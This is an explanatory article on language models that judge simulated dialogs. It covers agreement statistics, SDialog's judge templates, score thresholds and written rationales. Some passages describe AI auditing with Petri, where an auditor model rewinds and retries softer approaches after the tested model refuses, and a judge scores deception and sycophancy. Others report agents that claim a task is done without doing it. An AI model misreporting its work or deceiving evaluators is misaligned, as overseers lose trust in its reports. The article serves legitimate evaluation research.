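# Language models as judges of simulated dialogs: scoring realism, refusal and persona adherence, and how far the scores can be trusted

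## What does it mean for a language model to judge a simulated dialog?

A simulated dialog is a conversation in which a language model stands in for at least one person. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a text, here a dialog, rather than take part in it. It reads the dialog and a set of instructions, then returns a yes or no, or a number, sometimes with a written reason called a rationale. Researchers use LLM judges mainly because they can now simulate far more conversation than they have time to read.

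Suppose a team is building a telephone support agent and, before any real customer speaks to it, has a second language model play the customers in 200 calls. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source toolkit for this kind of work, uses the same number of generated call-centre dialogs for each model it compares. The team wants to know how many of the calls sound real, how many contain a refusal, and in how many the simulated customer drops its assigned character. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need about 17 hours to read them all, and would have to start again after every change to the agent. A language model can judge the transcripts instead, provided the team interprets its answers correctly.

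### Who simulates conversations, and why

Much of this work tests agents. In τ-Bench, one of the examples in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a language model plays an airline or retail customer to test whether a chatbot keeps to company policy. Real customers would be more informative, but recruiting them for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Other groups simulate dialogs for the transcripts themselves. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a line of research that trains models to write the user's side of a conversation, mostly to produce extra training data for assistants. A judge can then filter what goes into the training set.

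A third use is auditing, which means probing a model for behaviour its developers would not want. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research.

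In all of these settings, a poor simulation can distort the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users on the same tasks and found that the simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. An agent that does well with them may do worse with real users. But most LLM judges score only the assistant. *MirrorBench* (2026) is among the works that use the judge to score the simulated user instead.

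### Why human raters and word counts fell short

Human rating is slow and costly, and raters often disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, which six volunteers had each scored from 0 to 4. When rating how well a message described the change, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Whether a phone call sounds real is hardly less subjective, so one person's label is a weak standard for judging it.

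An older automatic alternative is BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many words and short word sequences a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence written by a person. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows why this works badly for conversation. In one example, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The recorded reply declines and asks for something active, while the model's reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's scores 0 because they share no words.

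Liu and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings by rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse). On Twitter conversations the best word-overlap metric reached 0.36, and on technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system none of them differed reliably from zero. Ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated with each other at about 0.95. The metrics are even harder to apply to simulated calls, which never took place and so have no recorded reply to compare with.

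The present practice dates from 2023. Several groups had already tried using language models as judges, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study and gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chat models, and asked GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. The study measured general preference between two assistants' answers. It did not have anyone play a customer or ask the judges whether a conversation could have happened.

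Evidence on whole dialogs followed within months. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) had 30 models rate dialogs for coherence, engagingness and similar qualities. ChatGPT's ratings matched the reference labels best, with an average correlation of 0.64. But GPT-4 had supplied the labels for five of the six dialog collections, so much of that correlation is agreement between two OpenAI models.

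LLM judging had become ordinary practice by 2026. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found it in 46% of the 2025 conference papers on text generation that it analysed, and human evaluation in 43%. Only 16% of that year's papers compared the two. In such comparisons, LLM judges agree moderately well with human ratings of overall quality but less well on narrow criteria such as fluency and coherence, for which the median correlation was near or below 0.4. This weaker agreement matters for judging simulated dialogs because realism, refusal and persona adherence are all narrow criteria.

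### What the judge is asked, and how it answers

Realism is how far a dialog could pass for one between real participants in the stated setting. The setting matters because a customer who gives an account number, a problem and a preferred remedy in three complete sentences would seem normal in a web form but odd on the phone.

Refusal means that a speaker declines all or part of a request, whether or not declining was right. For example, if the agent will not change a billing address because the caller failed the identity check, the agent has refused correctly. Persona adherence is how closely a speaker's turns fit the attributes assigned to that speaker, such as age, mood and occupation.

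A dialog can easily meet one criterion and fail another. If a simulated caller is meant to be rude but thanks the agent at every turn, it has left its persona, yet the call may still sound real because many real callers are polite. Realism doesn't guarantee a useful simulation either, since, as Zhou and colleagues note, a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work. They planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent, and tested the evaluation methods of four earlier studies on them. None of the four methods detected more than six of the ten kinds, and some of their combined scores were higher for users instructed to accept broken work.

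A judge can give its answer in several forms. A binary judgement is a yes or no on one criterion. The share of dialogs that get a yes is the judged rate. For example, if 164 of 200 dialogs get a yes, the judged rate is 82%, which may not be close to the true rate. A scalar score is a number on a stated scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 10. It records differences of degree that a yes or no can't, but someone has to decide what each number means.

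In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two dialogs and picks the one that better meets the criterion. Anthropic has measured the realism of audits by pairing each audit transcript with a real one and counting how often the judge picked the audit as more realistic. Comparing is often easier than scoring, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, and 200 calls already form 19,900. A comparison between two simulated calls also shows only which one is better, and the better one may still be unconvincing.

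### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements of the same dialog give the same result. Validity is how well the score measures the property it is named after. A judge needs both, but it is easy to establish that a judge is reliable and then assume that its scores are valid.

Suppose a judge treats every apology as a refusal. In one of the 200 calls, the agent says it is sorry that the bill went up, explains the charge and then refunds it. The judge labels this a refusal every time it is run. Its reliability on this call is perfect but its verdict is always wrong, so repeating the run would never expose the error. Only a comparison with something outside the judge, such as a careful human reading, could do that. If a judge's verdict on the same call changes from run to run, however, at least some of those verdicts must be wrong.

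In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven LLM judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what the claim covered or how strongly it was stated, and human annotators had confirmed that the correct verdict changed too. With the judges set to be at least 90% stable under the wording edits, they kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The material was scientific prose, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to phone calls. The same test is still useful there, because a judge can be stable and still miss real differences.

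Judges in ordinary use can also be reliable without being valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favouring answers in one position in the prompt. Their consistency was therefore partly a result of the order in which the answers were presented.

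### Agreement beyond chance

The usual evidence for a judge's validity is agreement with people. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of dialogs on which the judge and a human give the same answer. It can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other, as in the following invented example with 100 dialogs.

| | Human: realistic | Human: not realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
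| Judge: realistic | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: not realistic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Judge and human agree on 82 + 2 = 84 dialogs, so raw agreement is 84%. But each of them says "realistic" 90 times in 100. If they gave their answers independently of each other and of the dialogs, both would say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, is

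kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance level scores 0, so this judge is barely above guessing. The table shows why. Of the ten dialogs that the human found unrealistic, the judge caught two. A judge that answered "realistic" every time without reading anything would reach 90% raw agreement, which is better than 84%, and a kappa of exactly 0.

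Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is, so the same raw agreement can give very different kappas. Zheng and colleagues' 85% agreement came from choices between two answers, where random choice would agree half the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.70.

Critics of kappa object that two raters may both say yes most of the time because most cases really are yes, and kappa treats much of that correct agreement as luck. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, by Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On one feature, where nearly every trial fell into the same class, agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, constructed a case with 90% agreement and a kappa slightly below zero. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently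 and comes to about 0.80 for Shankar and Bangdiwala's constructed case.

AC1 looks like the wrong remedy for judging dialogs. A judge that labels every dialog "realistic" would get an AC1 of about 0.89, higher than the judge that caught two of the ten unrealistic dialogs. A team that wants to find its unrealistic dialogs needs a figure that drops when the judge misses them, as kappa does. But with only ten unrealistic dialogs, a few verdicts can change kappa considerably. If the judge had caught four of them instead of two, with two fewer false alarms, kappa would have been 0.33. The small sample is visible in the table's four counts but not in any single coefficient.

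With scalar scores, researchers often report a rank correlation instead of kappa. It can be high even when the scores differ, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. If a human gives five calls 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale and the judge gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But if the team counts a call as realistic from 6 upwards, the human passes none of the five and the judge passes four. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's developers found a related problem. Absolute scores were unstable across Petri's default set of test scenarios, while relative scores stayed informative. Scores like these can support a claim that one version of the support agent produces more realistic calls than another, but the team cannot use them to work out how many of its 200 calls sound real.

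## How does a template turn a dialog into a verdict or a number?

SDialog writes a stored conversation out as text, adds a question, sends both to a language model, and converts the reply into a true/false value or a number. Each step has a default that users can change, and some of the defaults affect the result.

### From a stored call to a judged rate

In one of the support team's 200 calls, a customer wants to change their billing address. SDialog stores the call as a list of turns, each with a speaker and a text. Anything else the agent did, such as looking up an account, goes into a separate list of events. By default, SDialog writes out only the turns, each as the speaker's name, a colon and the words spoken. A judge given this text gets the agent's promise to update the address but no record of whether the update happened.

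The question comes from a prompt template, a fixed text with named gaps. SDialog writes its templates in Jinja2, a Python template language that marks each gap with a name between double curly brackets. In one of SDialog's published examples, a customer called Robert wants a laptop for gaming and graphic design, and the judge decides whether a document would help him. The template reads "Does this document relate to what the user was looking for?" and ends with a gap for the document. SDialog supplies the conversation automatically, so the template has no gap for it. The judge returns true for a text about gaming laptops and false for one about cooking.

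Users can add as many gaps as they like. The ready-made judge for persona adherence takes two extra inputs, a persona and the name of the speaker meant to play it. By default, Jinja2 leaves a gap empty without warning when nobody supplies a value for it, so a programmer who misspells a name may send the judge a question about a missing document. The model will probably answer anyway. Reading a few completed prompts before a large run is an easy way to catch this.

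SDialog then calls the judge model, using the project's default model and settings if the user hasn't named one. The worked examples set these defaults to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each word, so a judge that inherits this setting can give different answers about the same dialog. A judge that inherits the default model may also be assessing dialogs that the same model wrote. SDialog's *Introduction* suggests avoiding this by using a model small enough to run on one's own hardware as the default and a more powerful commercial model as the judge.

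The model replies in structured output, filling in named fields of fixed types instead of writing freely. A yes/no judge returns a true-or-false field called `positive`, and a numeric judge returns a `score`. Both have an optional field for a written reason. Other software searches free text for the answer. NVIDIA's *llm judge*, a documentation page for the company's evaluation software, describes templates that tell the model to reason first and then write a line such as "GRADE: C" for a correct answer, which the software converts to 1.0. Structured output is easier for a program to read, but it doesn't make the verdict more likely to be right.

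SDialog has two general judges, for which the user writes the question, and five ready-made ones.

| Judge | What it assesses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `LLMJudgeYesNo` | Any yes/no question | Yes or no |
| `LLMJudgeScore` | Any question of degree | Number, 1 to 5 by default |
| `LLMJudgeRealDialog` | Whether the dialog is real or machine-generated | Yes or no |
| `LLMJudgeRealDialogLikertScore` | The same | 1 (definitely synthetic) to 5 (definitely real) |
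| `LLMJudgeRealDialogScore` | The same | Number, 0 to 10 by default |
| `LLMJudgeRefusal` | Whether the dialog contains a refusal | Yes or no |
| `LLMJudgePersonaAttributes` | Whether a named speaker fits a persona | Yes or no |

The documentation lists what the ready-made judges return but not the wording of their questions. A team that uses one should copy the wording from the code and publish it with the results, because a rate labelled "realism" could come from different questions, such as "Did a human write this?" or "Could this call have happened?"

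SDialog uses evaluators to combine single answers into a figure for the whole set. `FrequencyEvaluator` returns the rate of positive judgments as a number from 0 to 1, and `MeanEvaluator` returns the average score. `DatasetComparator` applies the same evaluators to several sets of dialogs and puts the results in one table.

SDialog's *Evaluation & Comparison* compares a candidate set of dialogs with a reference set, and one of these can consist of real conversations. An example in the *Introduction* includes human dialogs as a baseline, which is well worth the extra calls to the judge. If the judge accepted 98% of real calls, a rate of 82% for simulated calls would be disappointing. If it accepted only 70% of real calls, the 82% would reflect the judge's behavior more than the quality of the simulation.

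SDialog can also run a judge during a conversation. In one example, two yes/no judges check whether the other speaker has shown professional expertise or has mentioned something emotional, such as an illness or a promotion. A yes adds an instruction to the agent, for instance to skip basic explanations. The instruction stays in force for the rest of the call, so a wrong verdict can affect the conversation itself as well as distort a statistic.

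### What the agent said and what it did

Burdisso and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on a telephone support agent. They built the same agent on four models with 0.6, 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. During a conversation, the agent could call three functions, known as tools, to verify a customer's account, change an address or list service plans.

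GPT-4.1 played 20 customers. Ten wanted to change their billing address, which the agent may do only after verifying the account. The other ten asked about service plans, which requires no verification. The customers ranged from rude to very polite, and each called every agent ten times, giving 200 dialogs per model size.

GPT-4.1 also judged the calls by answering a custom yes/no question, which the paper gives as "Did agent ask for verification?" A separate program that used no language model checked the recorded events. An address call passed only if the agent had used the verification tool and then the address tool. A service-plan call passed if the agent had looked up the plans without verifying the account first. Each figure in the table is a share of 100 dialogs.

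| Model size | Address change: asked for verification | Address change: correct tools | Service plans: asked for verification | Service plans: correct tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 8B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The judge found that the 14B agent asked for verification in all 100 address calls, but only 56 passed the tool check. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. An agent can ask for a customer number and then never call the verification tool, change the address before checking the account, check the account but never change the address, or tell the customer that everything is done without calling any tool. All of these calls would get a yes from the judge and a 0 from the program. Burdisso and colleagues don't report how the 44 failed calls divide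 among these possibilities, so it isn't clear what the 14B agent was doing wrong.

The gap is wider for the smallest model, which asked for verification in 82 address calls but completed the correct steps in one.

The 8B agent's words and actions also did not match in some of the 100 service-plan calls. The agent asked for verification in 38 calls, and 82 passed the tool check, so at least 20 must belong to both groups (38 + 82 − 100). If the judge was right about those calls, the agent asked the customers to verify themselves but looked up their plans without having run the verification tool.

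A judged rate can make a bad agent look good, because an agent that does very little also asks few unnecessary questions. Asking for verification is a fault in a service-plan call, so a lower rate is better. The 1.7B agent has a lower rate (0.18) than the 8B agent (0.38), but it passed the tool check in none of its calls.

A language model is a reasonable choice for judging what someone said in a transcript, but a program that reads the event record is better for judging what the software did. Such a program can also be wrong. SDialog's program checks only which tools the agent called and in what order, so it would pass an agent that verified the right customer and then saved the wrong address. It would also fail an agent that rightly stopped because the customer wouldn't identify herself, since the address tool would be missing from the record.

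Burdisso and colleagues recommend the 8B agent for this job, mostly because it handled the address calls better, passing 83 of 100 while the 14B agent passed 56. That difference is large for this number of calls, even allowing for the fact that the same ten customers made them all. The judge scored the same calls 0.97 for the 8B agent and 1.00 for the 14B agent, a difference of three calls, so a team with only the judge's scores might have picked the wrong model.

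Burdisso and colleagues did not compare GPT-4.1 or the ready-made judges with human raters, so the paper does not establish how often GPT-4.1's verdicts were right. They warn that LLM judges inherit biases from the underlying models and "may not always align with human judgments", and they recommend combining several evaluation methods, as they did with the tool check. They presented SDialog as a system demonstration at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, and the use case serves that purpose by showing that the pipeline runs from start to finish. It gives no evidence about the ready-made judges for realism, refusal and persona adherence, because it didn't use them.

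### Yes or no, a scale, or a comparison

Whether an agent asked for verification is a yes/no question. Realism is more a matter of degree, which may be why SDialog has three judges for it, each with a different form of answer.

A yes/no judge is the easiest to check against people, since a human can answer the same question and the team can count the disagreements. But the threshold for how convincing a call must be to get a yes is left to the judge, and it may differ from the team's.

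SDialog's scale runs from 1 to 5 but describes only the two ends, "definitely synthetic" and "definitely real", so a 3 could mean that the call was half convincing or that the judge couldn't tell. *UQLM* (2025), which presents a Python package for estimating how uncertain language models are, has a three-way option with "uncertain" as a separate answer worth 0.5. This makes each answer clear, but an average of 0.5 is still ambiguous because it could come from two uncertain answers or from one correct and one incorrect.

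The extra steps in a scale from 0 to 10 help only if the judge uses them consistently. If the template doesn't explain how a 6 differs from a 7, the model has to infer the difference. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested several ranges and found that none was consistently better across judge models and datasets. A team would do better to try two scales on a sample of its own calls and compare the scores with human ratings than to copy a scale from another project.

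Software often converts these scales to a range from 0 to 1, but not always in the same way. NVIDIA's five-point template turns grades 1 to 5 into 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, while UQLM's five-point scale uses 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every call got the middle grade, the average would be 0.6 with NVIDIA's template and 0.5 with UQLM's. Neither average is a percentage, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

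The remaining option is to compare calls with each other. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) describes single scores and pairwise comparisons as the two typical ways of using an LLM judge. SDialog has no ready-made pairwise judge, so its users would have to write one. Pairwise comparison has the advantage that nobody needs to define what a score of 7 means. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one set of calls wins.

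The meaning of a win rate depends on which calls the simulated ones are compared with. A 50% win rate against real calls means the judge can't tell them apart, while the same rate against calls from last month's version means the simulation hasn't improved. Pairwise results can also contradict single scores, since a judge may score one call higher but prefer the other when comparing them directly.

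### Using the probabilities behind a score

When a model writes a score, it first assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software usually takes the most likely token or draws one at random, and the other probabilities are lost. G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps them. It multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

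score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is a score on the scale and p(s) is the probability that the judge gives that score. Suppose a judge rates the realism of two calls from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities.

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Call B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 |

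For Call A the sum is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. The most likely score is 4 for both calls, although the judge leaned towards 5 for Call A and towards 2 or 3 for Call B. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that many different sets of probabilities have the same most likely score, so keeping only that score discards their differences. It identifies this loss as a main reason why single scores and pairwise comparisons conflict. Calls A and B tie at 4, but a judge that saw them side by side might well prefer A.

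Later work supports G-Eval's central idea. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the weighted score consistently beat the most likely one, whether the judge rated one item, compared two or ranked a list. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned in writing before scoring, because nearly all the probability was then often on a single number and the two methods gave almost the same result. Leaving the reasoning out often improved performance, especially for the weighted score, so a team may have to choose between a more informative number and a written reason.

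*JudgeMoE* also found that weighted scoring usually did better. It then combined the probabilities of several judges, using a small extra model to set how much each judge counted for each item. Compared with the strongest single judge, this improved the rank correlation in 12 of 16 test settings, and by about 0.04 on average across all 16. That gain is modest given that several judges must run on every item, and the best way of combining them varied with the task.

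The weighted score can hide a judge's uncertainty. A judge that gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 1 and 0.5 to a score of 5 produces a 3, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 3. A person should probably read the dialog in the first case but needn't in the second. Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown for realism.

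Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, and SDialog's structured output has fields only for the score and the reason. A team can instead estimate the probabilities by running the judge many times at a temperature above zero. If 20 runs on Call A give twelve 4s, six 5s and two 3s, the average is again 4.2. SDialog's cache, which stores results for reuse, should be off for this, or the 20 answers may be copies of a single answer. Scales that go up to 10 can cause another problem. Some models write 10 as two tokens, so the probability of "1" as the first token covers both 1 and 10.

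SDialog can also ask for a decimal score. The model writes a number such as 3.7, and the software still discards the probabilities of everything else the model might have written, so the score is not an average weighted by those probabilities.

### Turning scores into rates

Readers of an evaluation often want to know how many calls were realistic, and they can't get that from an average of 3.56. The team has to choose a threshold and count the calls that reach it. Suppose the judge scored the 200 calls as follows.

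| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 10 | 24 | 46 | 84 | 36 |

With the same calls and the same judge, the judged rate depends on the score required to pass. If a call needs at least a 4, 120 calls pass and the rate is 60%. If a 3 is enough, the rate is 83%, and if a 5 is required, it is 18%.

The pass rate also depends on whether a score equal to the threshold passes. hihelloai's *llm judge evaluator*, the documentation of a small evaluation tool, gives 3.0 as the minimum score to pass on a scale from 1 to 5, so a 3 passes. A recipe in SDialog's *Introduction* keeps dialogs whose realism is greater than a threshold, so with a threshold of 3, a 3 would fail. Of the calls in the table, 83% would pass under the first rule and 60% under the second. A report should therefore give the threshold, the rule and preferably the full table of scores.

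A threshold can apply to a probability instead of a score. Pipecat, a toolkit for voice agents, includes a judge that answers yes to a yes/no question when the probability of yes is at least 0.5. In the earlier example, the probability of a score of 4 or more was 0.9 for Call A and 0.6 for Call B. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both calls, and one of 0.8 accepts only Call A. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad calls through but rejects more good ones. That may be acceptable when the team is choosing training data and can easily generate more, but it would distort an estimate of how many calls sound real. Pipecat also reports the probability of its answer, so a user can find the close decisions and read those calls.

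The team should fix its threshold before it sees the results, ideally by checking which value best matches human verdicts on a separate sample. Otherwise it could easily choose the threshold that gives the best-looking rate. It should also use different judges to select dialogs and to report on them. If the team discards every dialog that scores below 4 and reruns the same judge on the rest, nearly all will pass, even if a person would find them unconvincing.

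### When the software cannot read the answer

Some replies can't be converted into a verdict or a number. The model may write "4 or 5" where the software needs one number, stop before finishing its answer, or decline to assess an abusive call. SDialog's numeric judge raises an error when the output is malformed, which makes the problem visible. But unless the team's code handles that error, one bad reply can stop a run of thousands of dialogs.

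hihelloai's tool allows two retries after a bad reply by default, but it also sets the temperature to 0 for consistency, so the model may well produce the same bad reply each time. Shortening the transcript or simplifying the question may work better. But if the team changes the prompt only for the difficult calls, it has judged them by a different method from the rest and should report that.

Some answers may remain unreadable. Suppose the realism judge answers yes for 150 of the 200 calls and no for 40, and the software can't read its answers for the other ten. Leaving those ten out gives a rate of 150/190, or 79%. Counting them as no gives 75%, and counting them as yes gives 80%. The team can report the number of unreadable answers and the 75% to 80% range, so readers can see how much those answers could change the rate.

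Leaving the ten calls out is safe only if they resemble the others, and often they won't. Very long calls are more likely to produce a broken reply, and a judge model that declines to assess abusive language will mostly fail to score calls with the rudest customers. In a test that varies politeness, as SDialog's does, almost all of those missing scores would be for the rude customers.

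## What do the judge's written reasons add?

SDialog's judges return only a verdict or a number unless the user sets `reason=True`, which adds a short explanation. In the laptop example, the judge's reason for rejecting the cookery text was that it "discusses cooking, while the user is looking for information about laptops". That reason is clearly sound, but a reason for deciding whether a customer sounds real is much harder to check, and readers can easily accept it because it is fluent.

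Asking a judge to write reasons may make its scores more accurate, depending on the judge and on how the software reads the score. The reasons can also help a person check a verdict if they point to particular turns in the dialog. They are an unreliable account of what led the judge to its verdict.

### Before the score or after it

Each token a language model writes depends only on the text before it. If a judge writes "4" and then a reason, the reason cannot have influenced the 4. If it writes the reason first, the 4 depends on everything in that reason, including any mistakes.

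The order of the fields in a structured reply therefore matters. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots need the full history of a conversation. They had GPT-5 compare two replies, first naming the winner on quality and justifying that choice, then doing the same for staying on topic. The quality justification came too late to affect the quality verdict, but it could affect the on-topic verdict. A team that asks about realism, refusal and persona in a single reply would have the same problem, which it could avoid by using a separate call for each.

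Some templates contradict themselves. One in *BoRP* (2026), a paper on scoring dialogs, tells the judge to form a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale". But the required output is a single line that starts with the score, so a model that writes nothing before that line has no written rationale to base the score on.

Reasoning models, such as GPT-5, do work through the problem in text before that line, though providers often hide this text from the user. The hidden reasoning can influence the verdict even when the visible reply starts with the verdict, but the model still writes the visible justification afterwards, as a separate text. SDialog's documentation doesn't specify whether the reason comes before or after the verdict. Its examples print the verdict first, but a program can print fields in any order, so you can only be sure by looking at a raw reply.

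Changing the order can also shift the scores. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had several models score 25 sets of generated dialogs ten times each, and the average scores were generally higher when the reasons came first. The study didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores may not be more accurate. A team that changes the order halfway through a project shouldn't compare its old scores with its new ones.

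### Do reasons make the scores more accurate?

Results from an early test were encouraging. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations with human ratings of each reply. They varied how the prompt asked ChatGPT to answer and averaged 20 ratings per reply. The table gives the correlation with the human ratings. Groundedness is whether a reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation.

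| What the prompt asked for | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| An answer in any form | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Analysing before scoring gave the best result on three of the four qualities, including naturalness, the closest to realism. But the written analysis can't explain all of the improvement, because correlations also rose when the explanation came after the score and so could not have affected it. When ChatGPT could answer in any form, it mostly wrote just a number, yet it did better than when it had to give only a number. On coherence, it also did better this way than with either kind of explanation.

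The wording of the request must account for some of the gain. Chiang and Lee suggest, but didn't test, that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. They advise always asking for an explanation, but found that asking for it before the score was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than asking after.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports less favourable results. Four judge models scored pairs of replies from 1 to 9, either directly or after a brief explanation. A judge was right if it gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred, and a tie counted as half right. The study used 2,985 pairs from the RewardBench collection and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two of the judges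 when they scored each reply separately.

| Judge and test | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Weighted score, with explanation | Weighted score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 81.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 74.9 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

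Across all four judges, weighted scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The study attributes this to explanations narrowing the spread of probabilities across scores. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Once a judge has written that a customer's answers are too complete, it is nearly certain to give a low score, even if it could almost as easily have started by praising the customer's tone.

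SDialog keeps only the score the model writes, so the two "most likely score" columns are the better guide for its users. In those columns, explaining first improved results by between one and three points in three of the four rows and lowered them by 2.6 points in the other.

Writing an explanation usually helped when the judge had to pick the better of two replies without scoring them. Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for judging, was right 75% of the time on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33% without one, which is worse than guessing.

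The two studies' results may differ partly because Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings, each with its own explanation, which restores some of the spread that a single explanation removes. Both studies used models that are well out of date, none of them a reasoning model, to judge single replies. A team with simulated calls would have to score a sample with and without explanations and compare both sets of scores with human ratings.

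### Reasons that a person can check

The auditing tool Petri, for example, produces reasons designed to be checked. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which the company develops with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. A researcher writes a short scenario, such as one in which a user near the start of a manic episode wants support for reckless plans. An auditor model invents the user and any software tools the story needs, then talks to the tested model for up to 30 turns by default. An optional filter screens out auditor messages that look unrealistic. If the tested model declines to help, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a softer approach, and the tested model has no memory of the abandoned attempt.

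The judge reads every branch of the conversation and gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy. In its justifications, it cites messages by label, such as M3. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends using these citations to check any score that looks wrong. Petri's *Scorer* shows that the original version also returned quoted passages. Transluce's software has a similar option that lets a judge's explanation link to the transcript.

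A HackerNoon article says Petri's judge first extracts highlights and citations and then bases its analysis on them. Petri's own documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, doesn't mention a separate extraction step. It describes a judge that reads the numbered transcript and then produces a score and a justification for each dimension. Citations help the reader either way, but they can improve the scores only if the judge writes them before scoring.

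Citations are better for finding false alarms than for finding misses. According to *Interpreting Results*, the judge justifies scores above 1. If it overlooks a lie and gives deception a 1, there may be no justification to check, so someone also has to read a sample of the low-scoring transcripts. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when researchers combined the scores with careful reading, but they can't read every transcript. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 362 audits of each model and had three judge models score every one.

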